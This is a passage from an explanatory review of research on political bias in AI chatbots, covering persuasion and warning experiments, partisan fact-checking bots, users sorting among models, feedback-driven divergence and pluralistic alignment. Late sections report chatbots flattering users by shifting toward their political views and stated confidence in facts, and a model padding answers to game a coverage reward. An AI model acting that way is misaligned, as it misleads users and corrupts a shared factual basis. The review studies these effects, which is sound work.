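DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a different result. They published their main prediction in advance, then ran an experiment with 2,144 Americans between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control increases the amount and quality of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change the participant's mind in three rounds of conversation.

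Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens. The control group saw nothing about bias. The second group read that AI systems in general may be biased. The third read that ChatGPT had been trained on a lot of material slanted against their own party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth group read the same warning plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

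On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points in the control group and by 0.86 in the fourth group. The strongest warning therefore cut persuasion by

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 ≈ 28%

with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The shorter partisan warning cut it by 23%. The general notice had no detectable effect.

That last result may help explain why the warnings about the writing assistant failed. A warning seems to work only if people know which way the source leans and see it as leaning against them. The kind of product could also matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. People using a writing assistant have nobody to argue with, because its words become part of their own essays. Nobody has tested the same warning on both products, so these explanations are guesses.

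Even a successful warning left most of the influence in place. If the same 28% reduction applied to the average shift in the British experiments, 9.4 points would become 6.8. People can also change their minds when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments of Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to do this. Those experiments can't show how much knowing helped them resist, because there was no comparison group that didn't know.

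A declared viewpoint also differs from the warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison used, which told each person that ChatGPT was biased *against* that person's party. People who choose a model with a declared viewpoint will often choose one on their own side, and learning that a chatbot shares their politics might make them less careful. The best evidence that disclosure works therefore comes from people who were told that the chatbot was biased against their side, which may not match how most people would use these models.

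A declaration might also put people off using a model. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI presented as having values. That could protect them from slant, but people who rely less on a model don't necessarily judge its claims more accurately.

### When people discount a correct answer

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT argued for the view that most academic economists hold. In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warning would have been useful against a misleading chatbot, but here it made people less likely to accept a correction. A similar warning would presumably cause the same problem for a chatbot that checks facts.

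The warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether a belief fitted the person's party. People seem to have treated ChatGPT as an opponent in general instead of asking which of its claims its bias would explain. An ideal listener would be more selective. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left. If ChatGPT then argues against rent control, Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers implies that it should be *more* convincing, because it is arguing against its supposed bias.

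This is a problem for declared-viewpoint models, because a progressive chatbot that told conservatives something true and important would start at a disadvantage. Neutral assistants face it too, because politicians could make any assistant look partisan, however balanced its answers were. The researchers made the same chatbot look like an enemy of either party, partly by selecting true facts about Altman's donations. The strongest warning also made people slightly less trusting of AI chatbots in general and less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

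### The *Financial Times* simulation

Mainstream chatbots might also move people toward one another. The *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested this in March 2026 in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He found that Grok moved users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left. All four moved people away from the extremes.

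The users were not real people, however. Burn-Murdoch had tens of thousands of answers to policy questions, which MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* identifies as data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), he had language models play the part of users and talk to the chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

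new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

This formula produces some of the moderation by itself, because any chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will close a fifth of the gap between users, however extreme that answer is. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), a chatbot at −0.2 would move users at −0.9 and +0.9 to −0.76 and +0.68, shrinking the gap between them from 1.8 to 1.44. A chatbot at −0.9, as extreme as the first user, would leave them at −0.90 and +0.54, which is also a gap of 1.44.

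Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from the British persuasion experiments, but those tested models that were trying to persuade real people. Rosen-Birch also says the analysis ignores sycophancy. This seems unfair, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still drew committed partisans toward the middle when they had information about the users' politics.

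The simulation is therefore useful evidence that chatbots' answers are fairly moderate and don't simply follow the user, but very weak evidence about how much real people change their opinions.

In an experiment by ZEW, a German economic research institute, researchers randomly assigned 811 Americans to one of two chatbots. One used fact-checked arguments to try to move people toward the middle on support for Ukraine, and the other had a neutral conversation on the same subject. Views became less polarized among people who talked to the first chatbot than among those who talked to the second. This shows that a chatbot can moderate people's opinions when its makers give it that goal, but not that a neutral assistant will do so without that goal.

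### What the results favor, and the missing experiment

The best argument for a neutral assistant from these experiments is that many people don't notice a slant. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, slanted chatbots moved people further than a neutral one did. When millions of people use an assistant without thinking about its politics, reducing its slant seems safer than relying on them to notice it or on a warning that may remove only a quarter of the slant's effect.

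The case for declaring a viewpoint is strongest when a chatbot will be slanted anyway. A campaign can make a small open-weight model highly persuasive, and a rule for the leading companies wouldn't stop it. A label stating which way such a chatbot leans should help its opponents somewhat, but a general notice that AI can be biased probably won't. Neutral assistants may not be harmless either, since the neutral chatbot made obscure liberal policies more popular.

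None of these experiments compared one neutral assistant with many partisan ones in everyday use. Participants had only one or a few short sessions. Science Media Centre Spain quotes an expert who points out that participants in the election experiments had volunteered and knew they were in a study. The researchers also chose the model, so the results can't show what happens when people pick a chatbot they already agree with, or whether talking to an opposing one the next day cancels the first one's effect.

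Researchers could compare the effects of neutral and partisan chatbots by adapting Broockman and Kalla's experiment with Fox News viewers and paying people to use an assigned chatbot for several months. One group would get a neutral assistant, another an openly partisan chatbot from its own side, a third a partisan chatbot from the opposing side, and a fourth both partisan chatbots. The researchers would need to test people's knowledge as well as their opinions, because two groups could end up with equally moderate opinions but very different beliefs about the facts. They should also test people again after the payments stopped to see whether any changes had lasted.

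## How users choose between models, and how their feedback changes them

A market of partisan chatbots gives a user a balanced view only if that user consults more than one of them. Recent experiments suggest that many people prefer a chatbot that shares their politics, much as newspaper readers did a century ago. These choices could also change the chatbots. For example, if a company trains its model on feedback from mostly conservative users, the model may become more conservative and attract more conservative users.

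### Fact-checkers that lean left or right

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking bots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and each had instructions to express its side's principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cite a fact-checking organization such as Snopes if they could.

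In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were false. Participants then questioned one bot about four headlines and the opposing bot about the other four, and rated each headline again. Nobody told them the bots were partisan, but they saw a list of the outlets each bot used. The left bot's list included the *Guardian*, MSNBC and *Mother Jones*, and the right bot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. In the second experiment, 293 other people saw the same lists and picked one bot to check all eight headlines.

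| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots assigned | Change in trust, one bot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

People tended to follow the verdict whether or not it was right. Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised it.

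Whether the bot shared the participant's politics mattered surprisingly little. It made no detectable difference with false headlines. With true headlines, the difference was clearest for news that favored the other side, as when a conservative reads a story that helps the Democrats. For such news, a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed only moderately distant. This slightly favors sources that neither side sees as an opponent, though it depends on how participants perceived the bots.

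The effect was smaller than that of DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning, which cut ChatGPT's persuasiveness by more than a quarter. A list of outlets is a much weaker cue than a statement that the chatbot is biased against your party. People may also care less about a single headline than about a belief they have held for years.

Both bots usually labeled headlines correctly, but the left bot was slightly more accurate. It correctly labeled 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, compared with 85% to 91% and 80% to 86% for the right bot. Both used the same underlying model, so the difference must come from their sources and instructions.

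The fact-checking organizations probably kept both bots accurate. He and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT, without web search, labeled only 15% of true headlines as true. The experiment therefore tested two partisan bots that shared some of their facts. A company that sells a partisan chatbot has no duty to consult the same fact-checkers as its rivals, and people would probably follow the chatbot's mistakes too.

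### Which bot people picked

When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals took the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives took the right one. Moderates preferred the left bot by about three to one. More than a third of conservatives also chose it, so political agreement can't be the only thing people wanted. Some may have thought the left bot's outlets were more reliable.

In a market split evenly between liberals and conservatives, these choices would make the left bot's audience 71% liberal and the right bot's 85% conservative. Most people on each side would never use the other side's bot.

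However, the menu had no neutral bot. People had to pick a side, so the percentages don't show how many would have preferred a neutral one.

### Choosing among four AI systems

Michael Heseltine, Christopher Bail and colleagues ran a larger experiment with existing AI systems for their working paper *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026). *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The 1,884 American participants evaluated answers from four systems and later chose one to use, with pay that depended on accuracy. Some saw the systems' brand names and others saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether participants saw political or general-knowledge questions first.

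Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid participants for accuracy. People may therefore have sincerely believed that the AI model closest to their politics was also the most accurate, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation would predict.

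Overall, 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among four models. Figures from Törnberg and colleagues imply rates of about 65% with neutral labels and 77% with brand names. Brand names therefore seem to increase loyalty, but most of it remained when participants saw only neutral labels. This loyalty needn't be political, since participants may have returned to the model they thought gave the best answers.

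The sorting was weaker than for the fact-checking bots, where the gap between liberals' and conservatives' choices was 53 points. If there were only two models, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party chose the model closer to its views. The bots' politics were obvious from their lists of outlets, so sorting might increase if models clearly declared their viewpoints.

Users also sort themselves outside experiments. On X, users can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

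A company's reputation can become partisan too. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later. Yet when Hall and his coauthors asked Americans to judge anonymous answers, Republicans and Democrats both thought OpenAI's models leaned toward the Democrats. People's feelings about a company may have little to do with its model's answers. If so, making the answers more balanced wouldn't stop people from choosing models along party lines.

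### How feedback could drive models apart

Törnberg and colleagues think political sorting could become self-reinforcing. People with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users' feedback, and the models grow apart, which gives people a stronger reason to sort. The researchers call this the centrifugal alignment spiral.

Feedback has already changed a major chatbot in an unwanted way. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic and, according to *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, promised to rely less on short-term feedback. That update pleased individual users too much, whereas in the spiral a model would adapt to the politics of its whole audience.

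To test whether this could happen, the researchers made two copies of a model and took 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. They then trained the copies as follows:

1. The original model wrote eight answers to each question, each of which picked one of the survey's options.
2. Fifty simulated users judged the answers. For one copy, on average 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans, and for the other copy the proportions were reversed.
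3. Each simulated user preferred the answer that was most popular with their party in the real survey and rejected the least popular one.
4. Training made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, using a standard method called direct preference optimization.

Finally, the researchers gave both copies 160 new questions with large partisan gaps, without saying who was asking. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three models. On average, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, those of GPT-OSS-20B to 20.6%, and those of Mistral-7B to 12.1%.

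In every run, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average than the other copy. If the feedback had no political effect, the chance of this result in all five runs of one model would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

The percentages make the political effect look larger than it was. The researchers also scored each answer as the share of Democrats who had chosen it in the survey minus the share of Republicans. Their figures imply that the average scores of paired copies differed by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, so many of the disagreements must have been politically minor or canceled one another out. Some were probably random, because training varies by chance. The main experiment had no pairs that received the same mix of feedback, so it did not measure how many.

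The effects sometimes spread to subjects that the feedback hadn't covered. The researchers removed every question on one broad subject, such as foreign policy, from training, then tested the copies on that subject alone. Qwen's copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt's wording, and the difference still followed party lines. Mistral's political shift carried over mainly to economic policy, and GPT-OSS's was inconsistent. So, at least in some models, users' complaints about immigration could change what the model tells people about taxes.

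A smaller test, with one run per condition and an even smaller version of Qwen, looked at ways to strengthen or weaken the effect. With 10 simulated users per question, the copies disagreed on 20.6% of the questions. With 50, they disagreed on 32.9%, although the users' opinions were no more extreme. The researchers then replaced some of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population:

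| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The first quarter of pooled feedback removed about a third of the disagreement. The last figure is also a rough estimate of how much copies of this model differ by chance, since at that point both were learning from the same population.

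### One round of the simulation

These tests covered a single period of training. To study what repeated rounds of choice and feedback might do, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The probability that a user at position x chooses a model at position z is proportional to

e^(−α|x − z|)

where α is how much users care about political fit. Each model then moves toward the average opinion f of the users who chose it:

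new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back toward the center. In the main simulation, α was 4, η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01.

To follow one round by hand, put half the users at exactly −0.4 and half at +0.4. (In the simulation they were spread around these two points.) Place the models at −0.10, −0.03, +0.03 and +0.10. For a user on the left, the leftmost model is 0.30 away and the others are 0.37, 0.43 and 0.50 away, so the probability of choosing the leftmost is

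e^(−1.2) / (e^(−1.2) + e^(−1.48) + e^(−1.72) + e^(−2.0)) ≈ 0.36

The same calculation for a user on the right gives 0.16. The leftmost model therefore gets about 893 of the 2,500 users on the left and 401 of the 2,500 on the right. If their feedback matches their opinions, it averages

f = (893 × (−0.4) + 401 × 0.4) / 1,294 ≈ −0.152

This is further left than the model, so the model moves left:

−0.10 + 0.05 × (−0.152 + 0.10) + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ −0.1016

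The rightmost model moves to +0.1016 in the same way, and the gap between the two grows by 1.6%. In the next round, each attracts a slightly more one-sided audience. After the full 100 rounds, the models were much further apart and had politically distinct audiences, though no simulated company had planned to be partisan. Their starting and final positions had a correlation of 0.97, so tiny early differences largely determined which models ended up on the left and which on the right.

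When the researchers shuffled the feedback among users before it reached the models, most of the separation between the models disappeared. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect. In the simulation, users sorting themselves among the models is therefore not enough to separate the models, since each model also has to learn from its own audience.

The result depends heavily on α. If α is 2 instead of 4, the leftmost model's feedback averages only −0.079, and the model moves back to about −0.098. In this simplified version, small differences between models grow only if α is above about 3. The choice experiment is compatible with values of about 1, 2 or 4, depending on the task and on how different participants thought the models were. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the main simulation uses a value near the top of the plausible range. They also found that people's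 habit of returning to the same model can start the spiral in borderline cases.

Even when the spiral runs, the models in this simulation don't become extreme. Each model follows the average opinion of its users, and those opinions never change. Every user is at −0.4 or +0.4, and the pull toward the center keeps any model from settling beyond 0.33 in either direction. The simulation therefore covers models moving apart, but not the possibility that they also make their users more extreme.

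### How much of this applies to real companies

The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme. With a 60/40 audience, which is closer to the choice experiment's results, the average opinion in the simulation would be 0.08 from the center instead of 0.32, so the audience's pull would be a quarter as strong. Training with fewer passes through the data and smaller updates also greatly reduced disagreement between the copies, to 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

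The feedback was synthetic as well. Every simulated Democrat ranked the answers by the same party-wide percentages, whereas real Democrats disagree with one another and mostly give feedback on things other than politics. The models were small, and they answered multiple-choice questions. These simplifications make the mechanism easier to see, but the results provide little evidence of how strong it is in commercial chatbots, whose developers can filter feedback and also train for political balance.

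People of different parties choose different models, and training on different feedback produces different models. But nobody has shown that the differences created by feedback are large enough for users to notice and act on, which the spiral requires. The researchers suggest testing this by letting people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which. If Democrats and Republicans chose alike, the models' answers alone would be unlikely to start the spiral.

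Some evidence also suggests that hardliners don't currently end up using equally hardline chatbots. Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* simulation allowed for partisan differences in which platforms people use, and the chatbots still drew committed partisans toward the center. Hvylya reports that he assigned simulated users to chatbots according to YouGov data on each party's preferences. This suggests that the leading models are still fairly close together, but it can't show whether they will stay that way.

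### Approving of balance and choosing a side

Stray and colleagues found that people approve of balanced answers almost as much as answers from their own side, which seems to conflict with people's partisan choices. The researchers took the finding as a sign that a balanced model could satisfy partisan users.

Both results can be true, because a rating measures how much people like an answer, while a choice between products is all or nothing. Someone who likes the partisan chatbot only slightly better, and sees no other difference between the two, may use it every time. But a small advantage in quality, price or convenience may be enough for a neutral assistant to keep that person.

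The experiments also gave participants different tasks. Stray's participants rated anonymous answers with no alternative to compare them with. The people choosing fact-checkers saw the names of outlets they probably already liked or disliked, and had no neutral option. A better test would offer a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a neutral version of the same model, and record which one people still used after a few months.

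Sorting also has a benefit, because being able to choose a viewpoint is part of user autonomy. Andrew Hall, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, says that if companies offered models with different political views, "you have a choice and you feel less coerced". But he also asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe.

### Pooling feedback, and who chooses the pool

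Törnberg and colleagues suggest several remedies. A company could pool feedback from different groups or balance it before each update, and limit how far any update moves the model. It could also test how the model would change with a different mix of users. (It could instead tailor answers to each user, as ChatGPT already seems to do slightly when its memory is on, according to Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), but that would move the separation inside one model.)

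These steps may not be enough if whole companies attract different political audiences. A company with mostly Republican users can balance the feedback it has, but it can't learn much from Democrats who never use its product. Companies could share reference data, testing standards or independent audits. Törnberg and colleagues doubt companies would keep this up voluntarily, since each wants to protect its data and please its existing customers. They think governments could set standards that don't require companies to exchange users' raw data.

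Pooling feedback from all users suits a company that wants to be neutral. The maker of an openly progressive chatbot would have little use for it, since it would weaken the viewpoint the company sells. But if the chatbot's most committed users give the most feedback, a chatbot sold as moderately progressive could move further left while its label stays the same. Its declared viewpoint would therefore need to be tested again after each major update.

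The researchers themselves raise the main objection to pooling, that somebody has to decide whose preferences to include. Using everyone's feedback without adjustment would favor the people who use AI most. *The Politics of AI* reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026. If the parties were the same size and frequent users supplied all the feedback, about 55% of it would come from Democrats. A company could correct for party fairly easily, but it would then have to decide whether to correct for religion, age or region too, and what to do about small groups whose views the majority dislikes.

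Even a perfectly representative pool wouldn't guarantee neutrality. If 55% of the public preferred an answer that argued for the death penalty, pooled feedback would tend to push every company's model toward that answer. The models would no longer drift apart, but they would share a slant that competition between them could not correct. Maximum equal approval would handle this case better, because an answer has to satisfy both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Someone would still have to decide which groups count as sides. Törnberg and colleagues want the public to have a say in such decisions instead of leaving them to market share and whoever sends the most feedback.

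## One model that can present or adopt many viewpoints

When each viewpoint has its own model, people with different politics may use different products, and feedback could push those products further apart. A single model might offer the same range of views without splitting users across products. Researchers call this aim pluralistic alignment. It is a third option besides one neutral assistant and many partisan models.

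### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic. To compare them, consider an example from Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026): "Should the city expand car-free streets?" Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current rules.

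Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if

M(x) = W(x)

An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. If a user asked about car-free streets, the model would set out all three positions in one reply.

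A model is steerably pluralistic if it can answer from any perspective in a given set and reflect that perspective faithfully. For example, a user could ask for the view of someone who prioritizes access for people with limited mobility, and the model might argue for exemptions.

Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer y as often as some reference population G does:

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x)

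If a thousand residents each asked once, about 500 would hear that the city should expand car-free streets broadly, 300 that it should allow exemptions, and 200 that it should change nothing. Answering this way is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but as advice it amounts to giving each resident a partisan model at random.

All three approaches require someone to make a political decision. Under Overton pluralism, they decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. Under steerable pluralism, they decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a broad label such as "conservative" can reduce the people it describes to a stereotype. Under distributional pluralism, they decide whose opinions to match.

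Matching a whole population's average views can also hide large errors about groups within it. Suppose 80% of cyclists and 20% of drivers support car-free streets, and the two groups are the same size. A model that reverses these figures still matches the overall average of 50%.

Steering needs a similar check, because a model can move in the right direction and end up less accurate. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing its distance from real opinion before and after. Suppose 60% of Republicans support a policy, and the model supports it 30% of the time by default and 95% of the time when speaking as a Republican. The improvement is

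|0.30 − 0.60| − |0.95 − 0.60| = −0.05

The steered answers are slightly further from what Republicans think than the default was.

### An early method

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, built an early system that supports all three kinds. They trained six copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, on news and social media text from the left, center and right. When a user asks a question, each of these community models writes a comment on it. A larger main model then does one of three things:

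- For an Overton answer, it summarizes all the comments in one response.
- For a steered answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that.
- For a distributional answer, it works out the probability of each answer after reading each comment separately, then averages the results, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of the population, and their comments lead the main model to answer "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The system then answers "yes" with probability

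0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.53

Feng and colleagues tested whether a system with ChatGPT as its main model could be steered to reproduce the most common survey answer of a given American group. For supporters of a political party, the system gave that answer 54% of the time, compared with about 46% for ChatGPT alone. A user who asked for a party's view would still often have got a different one.

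Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model, but this design lets them add a missing community without retraining the main model. They first have to notice that the community is missing. The weight given to each community model also matters. If all of them count equally, splitting one of three communities into two raises its share from a third to a half.

### How much of the range models cover

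*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures Overton pluralism by asking people whether they feel represented. The final version of the study had 1,208 American participants, 60 questions and eight models. Participants wrote their own views, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented them, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a distinct viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that a model covers, averaged over all questions.

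Of 60 people, 49 wanted the government to regulate carbon emissions strictly, eight wanted to let companies emit, and three wanted regulation that took account of the economy. OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules, covering only the first group's view. Llama 4 Maverick recommended a balanced approach, covering only the view of the group of three. Both scored 1/3 because each covered one of the three viewpoints. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, giving o4-mini 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama 3/60, or 0.05. A model can therefore get a higher weighted score by siding with the majority.

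The unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3, out of 1, and from 0.22 to 0.36 on the 15 most political questions. The researchers found nine viewpoints on the death penalty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, which together had the support of only 3% of participants, while o4-mini covered six. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered none of the six viewpoints.

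These low scores don't necessarily mean the models ignored most views. If an answer gives each side two fair sentences, everyone might rate it 3, and its score would be zero. This could help explain why models that seemed more politically neutral tended to have lower OvertonScores (a correlation of −0.41, though from very few models). Maximum equal approval depends on whether both sides accept an answer to a similar degree, while the OvertonScore depends on whether each group finds its own view well represented, so a developer could do well on one and badly on the other.

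The eight models together covered 69% of viewpoints, far more than any one of them did. This is a reason to consult several sources, even when none is openly partisan. The study didn't test whether asking one model eight times would cover as many.

Developers can also train a model to include more views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching a reference list of perspectives and for not repeating themselves. Without the second reward, the model padded its answers to raise its coverage. The scores below come from an adjusted version of the OvertonScore test that uses an AI judge.

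| Model | Political questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, told to give many views | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to give many views | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to give many views | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Training brought a small model almost level with GPT-5.4, so Overton pluralism doesn't require a leading company's resources. But a machine wrote the reference perspectives and people only reviewed them afterward, so the small model may have learned another model's account of what people believe. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend measuring validity, the share of a model's perspectives that real people hold. If a model lists 12 perspectives and six of them are among the nine that people hold, its coverage is 67% but its validity is 50%.

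### Many voices under one owner

For a user, a steerable model is much like a market of partisan models, because the user can ask it for a socialist answer or a libertarian one. But one company decides which perspectives are available, how faithfully the model represents each, and what answer people get if they don't request a perspective. When RAI divided its channels among Italy's parties, each party had some control over its own channel, whereas libertarians may have no control over how a chatbot presents libertarian views.

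Some limits are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of what a company might exclude. Other cases are harder, such as whether to offer a Christian nationalist voice like Arya's. If the company refused, people who wanted that voice would have to go elsewhere, so a steerable model doesn't remove the need for competitors.

A single owner is less likely to reduce the number of voices in AI than in newspapers, because adding a voice to an AI model costs almost nothing. The greater risk is that all the voices share the underlying model's gaps. Partisan chatbots built on one model would have the same problem.

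Researchers disagree about whether a model that adapts to each user is pluralistic. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as steerable pluralism, because the model steers toward one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish personalization from pluralism, because pleasing one person doesn't show that a model can represent disagreement among many. The distinction matters most when the user hasn't asked the model to adapt.

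### When the model guesses the user's politics

A model's answers can change substantially when a user briefly states a political identity. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which the American parties differ most. By default, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the researchers added "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. By their main measure, this shift was eight times larger than the one produced by saying "progressive Democrat" instead.

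The researchers suggest that the models already assume they are talking to someone on the left. When asked to guess who was posing the questions, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, they guessed 75% of the time that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. But a model that leans left for other reasons might also assume that people want the answer it would give anyway. Some models may have read the Republican sentence as a request to answer like a Republican. The cause of the lean is still uncertain, but the experiment shows that a quiz given under one prompt can't measure how a model answers everyone.

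Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used more natural conversations. He preregistered the experiment by publishing his plan in advance, then ran 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer.

On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

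- GPT took a position and moved toward every user's view.
- Gemma, from Google, refused to take a position with anyone.
- Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and with almost nobody else, but it didn't move toward their views.
- Grok moved toward conservatives' views and gave liberals centrist answers.

A newer version of Grok no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Grok also adapted its answers on gun control to users who had revealed their politics only on other subjects. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave everyone the same answer. All six agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the systems that didn't adapt their answers on abortion were capable of doing so.

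GPT's behavior conflicts with OpenAI's own test, which counts amplifying a user's political stance as bias. The behavior is close to reflective neutrality, except that the users hadn't asked GPT to match their views. Claude's refusals were not neutral in effect, because the model sometimes answered conservatives but no one else.

Models also adapt to users who never state their politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with various political outlooks and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. These differences in confidence damage a shared basis of fact more than differences of opinion do, because users can't debate what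 to do about vaccines if their chatbots give them different accounts of how safe vaccines are.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer perspectives when given information about what the user thinks. Revealing a belief can therefore narrow an answer as well as bias it, and a developer that tests Overton pluralism only with anonymous questions could overestimate how many views its regular users get.

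### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Those audits used invented users, but shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested the answers real people got from their own accounts. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each person's questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, tariffs, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI judges, which weren't told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans).

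The repeated questions were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary each time. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, which is only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved answers toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, so a Democrat and a Republican would get answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than without it.

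ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice. The slant in its answers seemed to come from what they emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

These preliminary results suggest that the most dramatic audits overstate what ordinary users experience. Most people don't announce their ideology and then press twice for an opinion. But the Princeton comparison could understate personalization, because a chatbot can often access a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. A small slant in each answer could matter to a voter who asks dozens of questions during a campaign, though nobody has measured whether the effects add up.

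### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

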